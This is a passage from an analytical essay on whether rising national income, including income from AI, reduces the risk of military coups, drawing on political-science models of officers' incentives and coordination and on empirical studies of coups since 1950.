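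In this model, a permanently higher income does not change whether the elite would gain from a coup, as long as inequality stays the same. In a country twice as rich, the coup would save 60 in taxes and cost 100 in a normal year or 40 in an equally deep slump. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that rich democracies may last because their economies are more stable. In the example, a country where the elite never lost more than 40 per cent of its income would never have a coup. Slumps also endanger dictatorships, since the poor have less to lose by revolting. *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity* (Brückner and Ciccone, 2011) tested this part of the theory and found that democratic institutions in sub-Saharan Africa tended to improve after years of poor rain.

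Przeworski's capitalists also want to escape taxes, but they may be defeated, and he assumes that defeat would spoil their enjoyment of their income. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the elite's coup cannot fail and that well-being equals consumption. These assumptions remove both conditions necessary for wealth to deter a plotter, so their finding that average income doesn't matter follows largely from the model's setup. Their account of the elite's motive does not depend on those assumptions.

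### Who pays for sharing?

Sharing the gains from AI can itself create a motive for a coup, because someone has to pay for it. If the government taxes the people who own or run AI companies, they have a reason to want a different government, and that reason grows stronger as the government shares more. They would also be well placed to help a plot.

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that voters choose higher taxes where taxes do little economic damage, as when much of a country's income comes from natural resources, and that this may make democracy harder to secure. Taxes on income from AI might also do little damage. People may work less when the state taxes their wages, but AI systems would not, although high taxes could discourage companies from building more of them.

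Governments could instead redistribute ownership, for example by giving every citizen shares in AI companies. In the model, a lasting reduction in inequality lowers the taxes that voters want later and so weakens the elite's motive for a coup. Acemoglu and Robinson think land and education reforms helped democracy survive in Costa Rica after 1948. The danger comes between a reform's announcement and its completion, when the elite can still stop it. Acemoglu and Robinson cite Brazil in 1964, where President Goulart was trying to push through land reform despite opposition in Congress, and Chile in 1973. After the Chilean coup, 43 per cent of the land that Allende's government had expropriated went back to its former owners or left the reform some other way. Both coups had other causes, including fear of communism, so they illustrate the theory but are weak tests of it.

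But an elite that wants a coup still needs people to carry it out, and sharing the gains makes colonels less willing to help if a new regime would cancel their share.

Growth may not weaken an owner's motive to escape taxes through a coup, even if it leaves him much richer after tax. If his income rises from 100 to 1,000 and he then pays half of it in tax, he keeps 500, five times what he had before. Lipset's claim that redistribution matters less to people in a rich country seems to fit him. But if he is thinking about a coup, he will compare the 500 with the 1,000 he could keep. If he values income on a logarithmic scale, going from 500 to 1,000 matters as much to him as going from 50 to 100 would have before the boom.

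Growth does more to deter a coup if sharing costs a fixed sum. Suppose 30 in future taxes is enough to give everyone a decent living, and it stays at 30 while the elite's income rises from 100 to 1,000. A coup that destroys half a year's income would then cost the elite 500, and it would pay only if a slump wiped out more than 94 per cent of their income. But voters might demand more than 30. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the tax rate they want depends on inequality and not on average income, so the tax bill grows as fast as the economy, or faster if AI also widens the gap between rich and poor.

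The taxed elite must also be the people getting richer. An old business family might lose most of its income to competitors that use AI and still face heavy taxes on its property. Even during a national boom, that family would give up little by backing a coup and would still have taxes to escape.

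## The case that officers follow expectations more than interests

A business family that wants a coup needs officers to carry it out, and any officer who hears of the plan will want to know what the other officers will do. The theories above mostly leave this out and take the plotter's chance of success as given. If officers act more on what they expect of each other than on what they stand to gain or lose, making them richer may do little to prevent coups.

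### Battles, elections and coordination games

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that officers follow expectations more than interests. He compares three explanations for why some coups succeed and others fail.

One view treats a coup as a battle that the stronger or more skilful side wins. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, associates it with the strategist Edward Luttwak, who stressed secrecy, speed and tactical skill. Singh objects that both sides in a coup belong to the same nation and want to rule it afterwards, so neither wants to ruin it in a civil war. The side that is losing usually surrenders or flees.

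Singh interviewed officers who had fought for and against several Ghanaian coups, and most told him that their political beliefs had little to do with the side they chose. This counts against the view that a coup is a violent kind of election, in which each officer backs the side he agrees with. These officers wanted to be on the winning side, partly for their own sake and partly because they felt responsible for their soldiers. According to The Strategy Bridge, Singh thinks coups kill so few people because officers are reluctant to sacrifice their subordinates to a lost cause.

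Singh prefers to see a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", as the political science website Good Authority quotes him. Drivers, for example, don't much mind which side of the road they use as long as everyone else keeps to the same rule. Officers do care who governs, but in Singh's account they care more about not ending up on the losing side or shooting at their own army. A plotter with few troops can therefore win if officers believe that most of the army has already joined him, and even a popular plotter can lose if they believe that it hasn't. Singh calls creating such a belief "making a fact", and the need to create it explains why both sides in a coup compete so hard to tell the public that they have already won.

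### Singh's evidence

Singh collected 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed participants for about 300 hours. *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (Anderson 2016) quotes his definitions. They resemble Powell and Thyne's, except that an attempt must involve part of the military, police or security forces, and a successful one must bring in a substantively different government. They exclude mutinies whose participants did not want power, such as those over unpaid wages. This exclusion is reasonable for a study of coups, but it removes many of the cases in which soldiers' incomes matter most directly.

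About half the attempts failed, as in the other datasets. Attempts succeeded most often when led by senior generals, less often when led by middle-ranking officers, and least often when led by junior officers and ordinary soldiers. Singh attributes this to a general's greater ability to persuade other commanders that the matter is settled. In *Seizing Power*, a review of the book, Sutton (2016) points out that a general may also command more force. Sutton notes that the other correlate of success in Singh's data is the outcome of earlier coups. Where coups have worked before, officers have more reason to expect the next one to work, although a weak government would produce the same pattern.

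Neither of these correlates is economic. Singh found that coup attempts were possibly more common in countries with low economic development, with regimes between democracy and dictatorship, or with successful coups in their past, but Sutton describes the part of the book on why coups start as largely inconclusive. Singh's argument about expectations covers what happens after a coup has started, so poverty could still make an attempt more likely.

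Seven of the eight cases that Singh studied closely are from Ghana. Singh groups them by the plotters' rank, and they fit the worldwide pattern only loosely. The two from the top of the army, in 1975 and 1978, both succeeded, though the first was an incumbent takeover, in which Ghana's military ruler pushed aside other officers. The attempt from the middle ranks in 1967 failed, but the one in 1972 succeeded. Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings and his supporters, acting from the bottom ranks, failed in May 1979 but succeeded in June 1979 and again in 1981. Seven cases from one country are too few to show much about success rates, but they are useful because the participants told Singh how they had made their decisions.

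The eighth case, the attempt against Gorbachev in Moscow in August 1991, is the hardest for the battle theory to explain. The senior military leadership supported the coup, and the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance. But Yeltsin's side convinced the army and the public that the plotters were elderly men without support and that soldiers were deserting them in large numbers. According to Orbach, the plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, they called off an attack on the parliament at the last moment, and the coup failed.

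Critics of Singh mostly accept that officers want to be on the winning side, and ask what makes them think a side will win. The Strategy Bridge cites Ghana in 1967, where the plotters caused enough confusion to keep senior officers from resisting but lost when mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them. Anderson argues that a coup means something different in a country used to frequent bloodless coups than in one like Chile, where the 1973 coup broke with a democratic tradition. Orbach objects that Singh's data begin in 1950, which leaves out the coups of interwar Europe, China and Japan, and offers two earlier counterexamples. In the German plot of July 1944, officers abandoned the conspiracy once they learned that Hitler was alive. In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers seized part of the city, and some generals were inclined to support them until the emperor ordered the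 army to put down the revolt.

Orbach rightly takes these cases as evidence that ideology matters. But in Germany, at least, ideology worked largely by shaping what everyone expected. Both the plotters and their enemies assumed that ordinary soldiers would not turn against Hitler while he was alive, so nobody believed the plotters' claims that the whole army supported them. Shared beliefs about who has the right to rule may protect a government as a majority of troops would, because each officer expects the others to share them. The 2016 coup attempt in Turkey is a greater problem for Singh, who thinks that street protests rarely stop a coup. The plotters took over a major television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks.

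### An army that wants to stay united

Officers might follow one another to keep the military from splitting, as well as from fear of losing. Geddes (1999), in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, reviews research on soldiers in many countries and reports a consensus that most professional officers value the survival and effectiveness of the military above everything else. The worst outcome for them is a civil war in which one part of the army fights another. For many officers, the decision to join a plot therefore depends mainly on how many others will join.

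Geddes models this as a game, with illustrative payoffs, between a majority of officers who would rather stay in the barracks and a minority who would rather take power.

| | Minority intervenes | Minority stays in barracks |
|---|---|---|
| **Majority intervenes** | Majority 4, minority 5 | Majority 0, minority −10 |
| **Majority stays in barracks** | Majority 3, minority −20 | Majority 5, minority 4 |

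Both groups do best when they act together. The minority gets 5 from a joint coup and 4 from staying in barracks, but it would lose 20 if it attempted a coup alone and failed. With these payoffs, it should act only if it thinks the chance that the majority will follow is above 0.62. Once it has acted, the majority gets 4 by going along and 3 by resisting. A small group that moves first can therefore bring along an army that did not want a coup.

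In Spain in 1981, a small group of officers seized the parliament, expecting the king and the rest of the army to accept the coup. Geddes cites evidence that most officers would have accepted it if King Juan Carlos had not telephoned senior commanders to say he would resist. Some officers obeyed him out of loyalty, while others took his opposition mainly as a sign of what everyone else would do.

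Interests still matter in this account, but money is only one of them. Officers also want discipline, freedom from civilian interference, and budgets large enough to attract good recruits and buy modern weapons. Geddes argues that many will join a plot only if they think the government threatens the military itself. A rich state can more easily pay for what officers want, which removes one source of grievance. It cannot buy off officers who think the government is breaking up the country, as many in Spain did when their government negotiated with Basque and Catalan nationalists. Geddes also lists armies in which service had become a standard way to get rich, including those of Nigeria, Thailand and, for a time, Bolivia. She assumes that most officers in those armies rank money high and some rank it first.

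### What a pay rise does to the threshold

The simple decision rule based on Gassebner and colleagues let a loyal officer keep his job whoever won. In a real coup, the winners may dismiss, imprison or kill those who opposed them. An officer then faces four possible outcomes:

| | Coup fails | Coup succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **He stays loyal** | S | D |
| **He joins** | −L | W |

S is still the value of his ordinary life, but he now keeps it only if the coup fails. D is what happens to a loyal officer under the new rulers, L is the loss from joining a failure, and W is the gain from joining a success. If p is the chance of success, he joins when

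pW − (1 − p)L > pD + (1 − p)S

Moving the terms with p to one side and those with (1 − p) to the other gives

p(W − D) > (1 − p)(S + L)

so his threshold belief is

p* = (S + L) / (S + L + W − D)

S + L is how much better off an officer is staying loyal if the coup fails, and W − D is how much better off he is joining if it succeeds. If D equals S, so that loyal officers are safe under either government, the formula reduces to the simple rule. The same formula applies to Geddes's minority, where S = 4, L = 20, W = 5 and D = −10 give the 0.62.

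The next table uses invented numbers for a colonel who values his present life at 1.

| Case | S | L | W | D | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 9 | 5 | −5 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary life worth twice as much | 2 | 9 | 5 | −5 | 0.52 |
| Ordinary life worth ten times as much | 10 | 9 | 5 | −5 | 0.66 |
| Prize worth twice as much | 1 | 9 | 10 | −5 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary life and prize both worth twice as much | 2 | 9 | 10 | −5 | 0.42 |
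| Winners leave loyal officers alone | 1 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Winners punish loyal officers more harshly | 1 | 9 | 5 | −15 | 0.33 |

Doubling the value of his ordinary life barely moves the threshold, because that value is small compared with the danger of choosing the wrong side. News can change his estimate of the coup's chances by much more. Suppose he thinks the coup has a 0.4 chance of succeeding, so he stays loyal, and then hears that two other garrisons have joined, which raises his estimate to 0.7. To keep him loyal after that, the government would have had to make his ordinary life more than 14 times as valuable as it was at the start. Assuring him that he would be safe under the new rulers would work almost as well, but the old rulers can't promise that.

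These results depend on the numbers. If the colonel's ordinary life were worth 9 to him, as much as he would lose by joining a failed coup, doubling its value would raise the threshold from 0.64 to 0.73. That would deter some officers, but not one who was 80 per cent sure of success. So the argument that expectations outweigh interests is strongest where coups end in executions and purges, and weaker where officers live well and the losing side gets early retirement.

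### A dividend that everyone would lose

Suppose now that the government pays every citizen a dividend, worth G to the colonel, and that a successful coup would end it for everyone. It looks as though he has more to lose by joining. But if the coup succeeds he loses the dividend whether he joined or not, and if it fails he keeps it either way. Joining is worth

pW + (1 − p)(G − L)

and staying loyal is worth

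pD + (1 − p)(S + G)

Both payoffs contain (1 − p)G, so it cancels, and the threshold stays at 0.50 however large the dividend is. Gallego and Pitchik's model suggested that shared benefits deter insiders only if a coup would put those benefits at risk. But the benefits deter one officer among many only if his own decision to join would put them at risk.

The dividend can deter an officer if his decision changes the outcome. Suppose the coup has a 0.7 chance of succeeding without him. On a scale where his ordinary life is worth 1, and ignoring the dividend, joining is worth 0.8 and loyalty −3.2, a difference of 4. If his help adds only 0.01 to the chance of success, the dividend deters him only if it is worth more than 414. For a general whose help raises the chance of success from 0.7 to 1, a dividend worth a little over 27 is enough.

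Tullock (1971), in *The paradox of revolution*, applied this logic to people who might rise up against a bad government. Everyone benefits if the government falls, including those who stayed at home, but each participant bears the risks of taking part and hardly affects the outcome. Apolte (2015) explains in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution* that the only people who have reason to join an uprising are those who expect a personal reward, such as a post in the new government. Tullock concluded that dictators have most to fear from their own high officials. Apolte criticises Acemoglu and Robinson for assuming that the poor will revolt once they are deprived enough, without explaining why any one of them would take the risk. Defending a generous government is a public good, just as overthrowing a bad one is, so each officer can leave it to others.

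The dividend no longer cancels out if a failed plotter loses it in prison. It then belongs in L, and a dividend worth 10 would raise the colonel's threshold from 0.50 to 0.67. He would fear losing his own share, whatever happened to everyone else's. A government could strengthen this effect by taking the dividend away from convicted plotters.

The calculation also assumes that the colonel cares only about his own dividend. Suppose ten million other citizens each receive a dividend worth 1, and he gives each stranger's loss a ten-thousandth of the weight of his own. Their combined losses then count for 1,000 to him, well over the 414 needed to deter him even when his help adds only 0.01 to the chance of success. Even a weak concern for others can therefore restore the deterrent, provided he believes his choice has some effect. An officer is more likely to believe this than is one protester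 in a crowd of a million.

A dividend might also deter a coup by changing what officers expect. If citizens who stood to lose the dividend filled the streets, as Turks did in 2016 for other reasons, an officer might think the coup less likely to succeed. But each citizen has the same reason as the officer to stay at home and let others defend the dividend.

### Who moves first

Interests still affect whether anyone starts a coup, because someone has to want power enough to risk prison before other officers have anything to react to. *When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026), an economics working paper, builds a theory on this. In this theory, the core plotters wait until their chances justify the risk and then move at once. The success rate of coups should therefore reflect what plotters stand to win and lose, and reveal little about how strong the governments are.

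If plotters like the colonel always moved as soon as the odds of success reached 0.50, and judged those odds correctly, half of all coups would succeed. Capozza offers this kind of explanation for why the real success rate stays near one half even though attempts have become much rarer. A better life under the existing government would raise the threshold, so plotters would wait longer and some would never see a good enough chance. Coups would be rarer but slightly more likely to succeed. By this reasoning, prosperity could prevent coups even if Singh is right that economic conditions have little to do with who wins.

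Capozza also gives a different account of the officers who hesitate. Because the winners purge the losers, waiting is dangerous, and undecided officers have a reason to pick a side early. This helps plotters with a reputation for savagery, as the last row of the table suggests, but only up to a point. Purges also hurt the winners, and a group that people fear too much is not worth joining. Extreme terror leaves a state that nobody wants to capture.

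Expectations can override even strong interests for everyone but the first plotters. Little (2017) models officers who want to join a coup only if others do. Once a regime has survived one attempt, everyone knows it is fairly strong, and each officer may stay loyal because he expects the others to, however unhappy they all become. But the same model has other outcomes in which officers attempt later coups, so their interests alone are not enough to predict what they will do.

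Interests can also affect whom officers expect to join. A claim that the whole army has changed sides is easier to believe if everyone knows that the army is unpaid and angry. In Apolte's model, each member of a group becomes disloyal if enough others seem to be. Disloyalty spreads to everyone if members expect the disloyal share of the group to exceed a tipping point, and dies out if they expect it to fall short. The tipping point depends on the members' interests. It is 57 per cent of the group if a successful rebel's reward is worth as much as the basic punishment for a failed one and the government has a 90 per cent chance of surviving when nobody defects. Halving the reward raises it to 75 per cent.

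A "global game" can link officers' interests and expectations more tightly. It is a coordination game in which each player receives a slightly different and imperfect signal of how strong the regime is. Without that uncertainty, "everyone joins" and "nobody joins" may both be stable outcomes. With it, under certain conditions, only one pattern of behaviour remains, and it depends on the payoffs. When the signals are very accurate, a regime falls if toppling it takes less than 1 − p* of the possible participants, where p* is the lowest chance of success at which an officer would join. For an army of officers like the colonel, that share is 50 per cent. If all of them valued their ordinary lives twice as much, it would be 48 per cent, so a regime that takes 49 per cent to topple would be safe after the change but not before. The dividend changes nobody's threshold if officers care only about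 their own payments and failed plotters keep theirs, so it gives nobody a reason to expect more loyalty from the others.

*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) fits a model of this kind to data on about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021. It separates the appeal of a coup, which determines whether anyone attempts one, from the strength of the regime, which affects whether an attempt succeeds. In this model, a person who stays out gets nothing whether the coup succeeds or fails, so the threshold is the colonel's formula with S and D set to zero. This gives 1/(1 + b/k), where b is the benefit of joining a successful coup and k is the loss from joining a failed one.

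Higher income and faster growth in the previous year are associated with a coup being less appealing, but neither is significantly related to regime strength. The estimates imply that doubling income would cut coup risk from about 8 per cent a year, the average, to about 6 per cent. Baker and colleagues do not claim these relationships are causal.

The split between appeal and strength comes partly from the model's assumption that an attempt happens whenever the expected benefit is positive, which means a regime's strength cannot deter anyone from trying. If plotters in rich countries held back because they expected to lose, this would show up in the model as lower appeal. The strength estimates also use only the years with coups (398 in the preferred version), which makes a real effect easier to miss. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that laboratory tests have given only limited support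 to the idea that people choose as global games predict.

Their data do show how much success depends on participation. Of 82 coups with broad support, 71 succeeded, while all 198 that they class as conspiratorial failed. The failure of all 198 may partly reflect how the Cline Center, whose data they use, records foiled plots. Broad support may also be partly a result of success, since a coup that is winning attracts supporters.

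In the same data, typical income was about $5,400 a head in years without a coup, but about $3,100 in years with a failed coup and almost exactly the same in years with a successful one. These averages suggest that income affects whether coups start but not whether they succeed. If Capozza is right, though, the similar incomes for failed and successful coups are weaker evidence for the second point than they seem. Plotters facing a stronger government would wait for a better moment, so failed and successful coups could occur at the same average income even if wealth made governments much harder to overthrow.

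## Do richer countries have fewer coups because they are richer?

Rich countries have fewer coups than poor ones. *Political Fragility*, a 2024 International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, puts the average probability of at least one coup at 28 per cent for countries in the poorest fifth and less than 5 per cent for those in the richest fifth. But rich countries also tend to have older populations, safer property rights and fewer past coups, and any of these, rather than wealth, might protect them. If so, a country that AI suddenly made rich might not become less prone to coups.

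### How strong is the pattern?

In the classic study, *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (1990), Londregan and Poole analysed 121 countries between 1950 and 1982. They found that a government's chance of falling to a coup depended significantly on its country's level of economic well-being. Because a coup might also damage the economy, they jointly estimated how income affects the chance of a coup and how coups affect income growth, and still found a "pronounced" effect of income on coups. They concluded that even a dictator who cares nothing for his citizens has a strong reason to promote growth, since a poor economy may lead to his overthrow.

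According to a much-repeated estimate, each doubling of income per head cuts the risk of a successful coup by 40 to 70 per cent, depending on the region. The economist Benjamin Friedman gives this figure in a book extract, The Globalist's *Thailand, Ghana and the Military "Coup Trap"* (2005), and credits it to "one classic study". He doesn't name the researchers, but says they also proposed the idea of a coup trap, which suggests he means Londregan and Poole. The figure is therefore best treated as second-hand.

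It is also much larger than the more recent estimate by Baker and colleagues, in which doubling income lowers the annual risk of a coup attempt from about 8 per cent to about 6. The gap between the estimates widens over larger differences in income. A country four times as rich as another would face 56 per cent of the other's risk on Baker and colleagues' estimate, 36 per cent if each doubling cut risk by 40 per cent, and 9 per cent if each doubling cut it by 70 per cent. The studies cover different periods and use different methods, and Friedman's figure is for successful coups only, so both could be right.

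Friedman's own example shows how loose the pattern is. Thailand and Ghana had almost the same income per head around 1980, but by 2005 Thailand's was $7,500 and Ghana's was $2,200. Ghana also had five successive military governments in the 15 years after its 1966 coup. But the Thai army overthrew the prime minister less than ten months after the extract appeared, and it seized power again in 2014. Ghana, which is still poorer, has not had a successful coup since 1981.

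Above a fairly low level, extra income may also do little to reduce the risk of a coup. Cebotari and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to predict coups in 192 countries from 55 characteristics. The model's predicted chance of a coup falls as income rises to about $2,500 per person, adjusted for differences in prices, and then levels off. Few coups happen in rich countries, so there may be little risk left for further growth to remove. The share of old people in the population was the best single predictor, ahead of income. Its effect is presumably indirect. A young population may bring unrest, or an old one may be a sign that a country has been developing for a long time.

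### How a coup trap works

In a coup trap, poverty makes a first coup more likely, and that coup makes a second more likely. The first coup shows other officers that plotters can organise in secret and win, and it installs a ruler who can hardly object in principle to taking power by force. If it also damages the economy, the added poverty raises the risk again.

Londregan and Poole found evidence for the first two steps. Richer countries had fewer coups, and a coup made further coups more likely. But they found little sign that coups slowed income growth. The trap in their results is therefore mainly political. Poverty makes a country more likely to enter it, and coups then make more coups likely without necessarily making the country poorer.

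Coups often recur in the same countries. Cebotari and colleagues find that about 80 per cent of the 97 countries that had at least one coup between 1950 and September 2023 had more than one. Bolivia had 23, Argentina 20 and Sudan 17. A country doesn't have to be extremely poor to have many coups, since in Przeworski's data Argentina was the richest country in which a democracy fell.

Coups would cluster in some countries even if no coup ever caused another. Imagine 100 countries whose risk of a coup never changes. Fifty are stable, with a 2 per cent chance of a coup each year, and 50 are fragile, with a 20 per cent chance. In the first year, there would be on average one coup among the stable countries and ten among the fragile ones. The next year, those 11 countries face an average risk of 18.4 per cent, because nearly all of them are fragile. The other 89 face an average risk of 10.1 per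 cent. Anyone who didn't know which countries were fragile would think that a coup nearly doubles the risk of another one.

Fragility might mean a divided army, weak courts or an unsettled quarrel between ethnic groups. If such lasting weaknesses explain most repeated coups, preventing one coup would do little to prevent the next, but if one coup makes another more likely, preventing it would reduce the risk for years.

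### Do coups make countries poorer?

Later research has mostly disagreed with Londregan and Poole about how coups affect income, at least for some kinds of country. *Political Man on Horseback* (Meyersson 2016) compares countries where coups succeeded with countries where they failed. Countries with failed coups are a better comparison than peaceful ones because they were also unstable enough for someone to attempt a coup. Whether an attempt succeeds also depends partly on luck. In Chile in 1973, for example, the plotters reportedly cut the phone lines of an admiral loyal to President Allende and sabotaged his car.

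Meyersson found that successful coups had opposite effects on growth in democracies and autocracies. In countries that had been democratic at some point in the previous five years, a successful coup reduced growth in income per head by as much as 1 to 1.3 per cent a year over a decade. In autocracies, successful coups were associated with slightly faster growth, though this result was less robust. Meyersson argues that the effects differ because a coup in an autocracy is often just the way one ruler replaces another, whereas a coup against an elected government tends to change the country's institutions.

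When Meyersson pooled all the countries, whether a coup succeeded had little effect on growth. This may help explain why Londregan and Poole, who did not compare successful coups with failed ones, found so little effect.

Grier, Grier and Moncrieff (2025), in *Uncertain Times*, found a larger loss without dividing countries in this way. They used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in income after successful coups with the change over the same years in countries that had no coup. Their "doubly robust" version adjusts for differences between the two groups in two ways, and the estimate is sound if either adjustment is right. Five years after a coup, income per head was 10 to 12 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, and the gap had not begun to close. They attribute most of the loss to lower investment, weaker rule of law and more repression.

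A second IMF working paper with the same main title, Aya and Tucker's *Political Fragility* (2026), gives a smaller figure. It counts failed attempts as well as successful ones and compares years with coups to years without them, giving more weight to the coup-free years that most resemble coup years in life expectancy, trade, reliance on natural resources, population growth and past coups. They found that growth was about 2.3 percentage points lower in the year of a coup, and that total growth over the next five years was about 5 points lower. Unlike Meyersson, they found no significant difference between democracies and autocracies.

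The drop in the first year is hard to interpret, because an economy already collapsing in March may have helped cause a coup in June. Annual figures can't show which came first, and matching countries on slow-changing characteristics doesn't solve the problem.

Foreign governments cause some of the economic damage that follows a coup. Aya and Tucker found that growth was 1.4 points lower in the year of a coup without financial sanctions, but 4.3 points lower when a coup and sanctions came together. Western governments often tacitly supported coups during the Cold War, as Meyersson points out, so the coups that Londregan and Poole studied may have done less economic damage than recent ones. Governments may also be more likely to impose sanctions after the most disruptive coups, in which case some of the extra damage would have happened anyway.

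Even if the loss of income is real, it adds little to the coup trap. Suppose a country has an 8 per cent risk of a coup each year and a coup makes it 11 per cent poorer. The loss would raise the annual risk to about 8.4 per cent if doubling income cuts risk by a quarter, as Baker and colleagues estimate, or to between 8.7 and 9.8 per cent if doubling income cuts risk by 40 to 70 per cent. *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, by postgraduate students at the London School of Economics, found that a coup in the past five years went with a rise of about 10 percentage points in predicted risk. Some of that difference must come from lasting fragility. But if countries get stuck in coup traps, the reason is probably politics more than lost income.

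### Comparing a country with its own past

Researchers can use fixed effects to separate the effect of income from lasting differences between countries. Suppose one country has an average income of $20,000 and a coup in 1 per cent of years, while another has an average income of $2,000 and a coup in 10 per cent of years. Income may explain the gap, but the countries may also differ in many other ways. A country fixed effect removes each country's own average, so only changes within a country count. If the poor country's income rises to $4,000 and its risk falls to 7 per cent, that is evidence for an effect of income. If its risk stays at 10 per cent, something else probably explains the gap. A region fixed effect is less strict and removes only the differences between regions, such as Africa and Latin America.

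This method discards all the evidence from comparing rich countries with poor ones, and since income usually changes slowly, what remains may be too little for a precise answer. It also removes only the differences between countries that stay constant over time. If a country's courts improve as it grows richer, better courts, rather than higher income, could still be the reason it has fewer coups.

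Gassebner and colleagues carried out the most thorough test of this kind. They reviewed 42 statistical studies of coups and found that researchers had proposed dozens of causes without agreeing on which ones to include in their calculations. A factor may look important when a researcher adjusts for inflation but unimportant when she adjusts for population, so researchers can, deliberately or not, choose the combination that favours their own theory.

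To solve this, they ran over three million regressions, testing 66 factors with monthly data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. Every regression included the seven most popular factors: income per head, growth in the previous year, democracy, whether the country had ever had a coup, and three measures of the time since the last one. To these they added every possible set of up to three of the other 59 factors. They did this once with region fixed effects and once with country fixed effects, which required leaving out the factors that never change.

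They then scored each factor by how consistently its estimated effects had the same sign. A score of 0.5 means that the estimates were as likely to be positive as negative, and 1 means that they were all positive or all negative. Gassebner and colleagues call a factor robust if it scores above 0.9.

| Factor | Score with region effects | Score with country effects |
|---|---|---|
| Income per head | 0.70 | 0.80 |
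| Growth in the previous year | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Any previous coup | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Democracy | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Government crises | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Secure property rights | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Share of democracies in the region | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Income per head failed both tests. Slow growth, purges, repression and general political instability went with more coups in both tests, while faster population growth, to the authors' surprise, went with fewer. Income inequality, oil production, education and the size of the military budget also failed. An earlier study, Galetovic and Sanhueza's *Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters* (2000), had also found that income level had only a weak effect.

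These results weaken the case that wealth prevents coups but don't refute it. Gassebner and colleagues warn that their test is very strict and that failing it doesn't show that a factor is irrelevant. With country fixed effects, their average estimate implies that doubling income would reduce the annual risk of a coup by about 1.4 percentage points. This is fairly close to Baker and colleagues' 2 points, but the margin of error is so wide that the true effect could easily be zero. With region effects, the average estimate is only about 0.2 points.

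Income may also affect coups through some of the other factors. If wealth prevents coups by making government crises less frequent, a regression that adjusts for crises would attribute little of the effect to income, even though income was the original cause. Every regression in the study adjusts for past coups, and many adjust for crises, strikes or property rights. The low score for income therefore means that income adds little once those other factors are known. It doesn't measure what would happen if a poor country became rich.

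The results for past coups support the view that coups cluster partly because some countries are fragile. Having ever had a coup was among the strongest predictors in models that adjusted only for region, but it was no longer robust when each country was compared only with itself. Gassebner and colleagues point out that this factor hardly varies within a country, because it never changes after the first coup. The three measures of time since the last coup mostly remained significant when taken together, so a recent coup may still raise the risk for a while.

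### What else might protect rich countries?

Secure property rights are one possible cause of both wealth and fewer coups. Where a government can take people's businesses and land, controlling the government is worth more, and the owners have a reason to support its overthrow. Secure property might therefore reduce coups while also attracting investment, so a country could be both rich and safe from coups without its wealth being what protects it. Gassebner and colleagues note that property rights were almost the only robust factor that a government can control directly. But they had property rights data for less than a third as many country-months as income data, so comparing the two isn't quite fair.

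In most countries that are now rich, incomes and institutions improved together over many decades. That makes it hard to tell which reduced coups, and even harder to predict what would happen if AI raised incomes within a few years while courts and legislatures stayed as they were.

Governments can also prevent coups by organising their armed forces to make it hard for plotters to work together. This practice, called coup-proofing, often involves creating a presidential guard or a second army to watch the regular army. Belkin and Schofer (2003), in *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk*, warn that coups may be rare both in countries where the danger is low and in countries where it is high. A poor dictatorship with three rival armies may go decades without a coup even though its ruler constantly fears one. If many poor countries are like this, counting coups would underestimate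 how much poverty raises the risk of one.

In Gassebner and colleagues' tests, the number of separate military forces had no robust relationship with coups. Coup-proofing may still work, because rulers who expect a coup have the most reason to divide their armies, and this could hide the method's effect in the statistics.

Outside pressure on new rulers to hold elections may explain part of the fall in coups since the Cold War. The world averaged 12 coups a year in the 1960s and 3 a year in the 2010s. Incomes rose in most countries over the same period, but so did this pressure. Marinov and Goemans, in *Electoral Reversals*, found that most successful coups between 1991 and 2001 led to competitive elections within five years, whereas the great majority of those before 1990 left the coup leaders securely in power. This shift came first in countries that relied heavily on Western aid. A plotter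 who expects to face voters soon stands to gain a few years in office rather than a lifetime, so he has less reason to risk a coup.

African figures fit this explanation only in part. The political scientist Patrick McGowan, cited in The Wilson Quarterly's *King Coup*, counted 54 coup attempts in Africa in the dozen years before 1990, 26 of them successful, and 50 in the next dozen years, 13 of them successful. If a smaller prize had made plotters more cautious, there should have been fewer attempts and, by Capozza's reasoning, a higher share should have succeeded. Instead, the number of attempts fell only slightly, and the share that succeeded fell from about half to about a quarter. Something seems to have made coups harder to complete, and neither rising incomes nor the duty to hold elections obviously explains it.

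A threat to cut off aid also works only on governments that need the aid. A state with a large income from AI could ignore the threat, as some oil exporters already can.

### The coups since 2020

Powell and Thyne's dataset lists 15 coups and failed attempts between the start of 2020 and September 2023, or about four a year. That is more than in the 2010s but a third of the rate in the 1960s. They were unusually concentrated geographically. All but one were in sub-Saharan Africa, and every country in the narrowly defined Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, had at least one except Mauritania.

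A Bolivian general tried and failed to seize power in June 2024. Soldiers took over Madagascar in October 2025 and Guinea-Bissau a month later, and a coup attempt failed in Benin that December. Counting the apparent attempt in Niger in August 2026, there have been at least 20 successful or failed coups since 2020.

Most of these countries are poor, which fits the old pattern. Cebotari and colleagues trained their model only on data up to 2019, and it gave a high probability to most of the coups between 2020 and 2023. But the Sahel was also poor in the 2010s, when it had fewer coups, so poverty alone can't explain why so many came at once. The IMF economists point to more immediate pressures, including the aftermath of the pandemic, worsening terrorist violence and political unrest.

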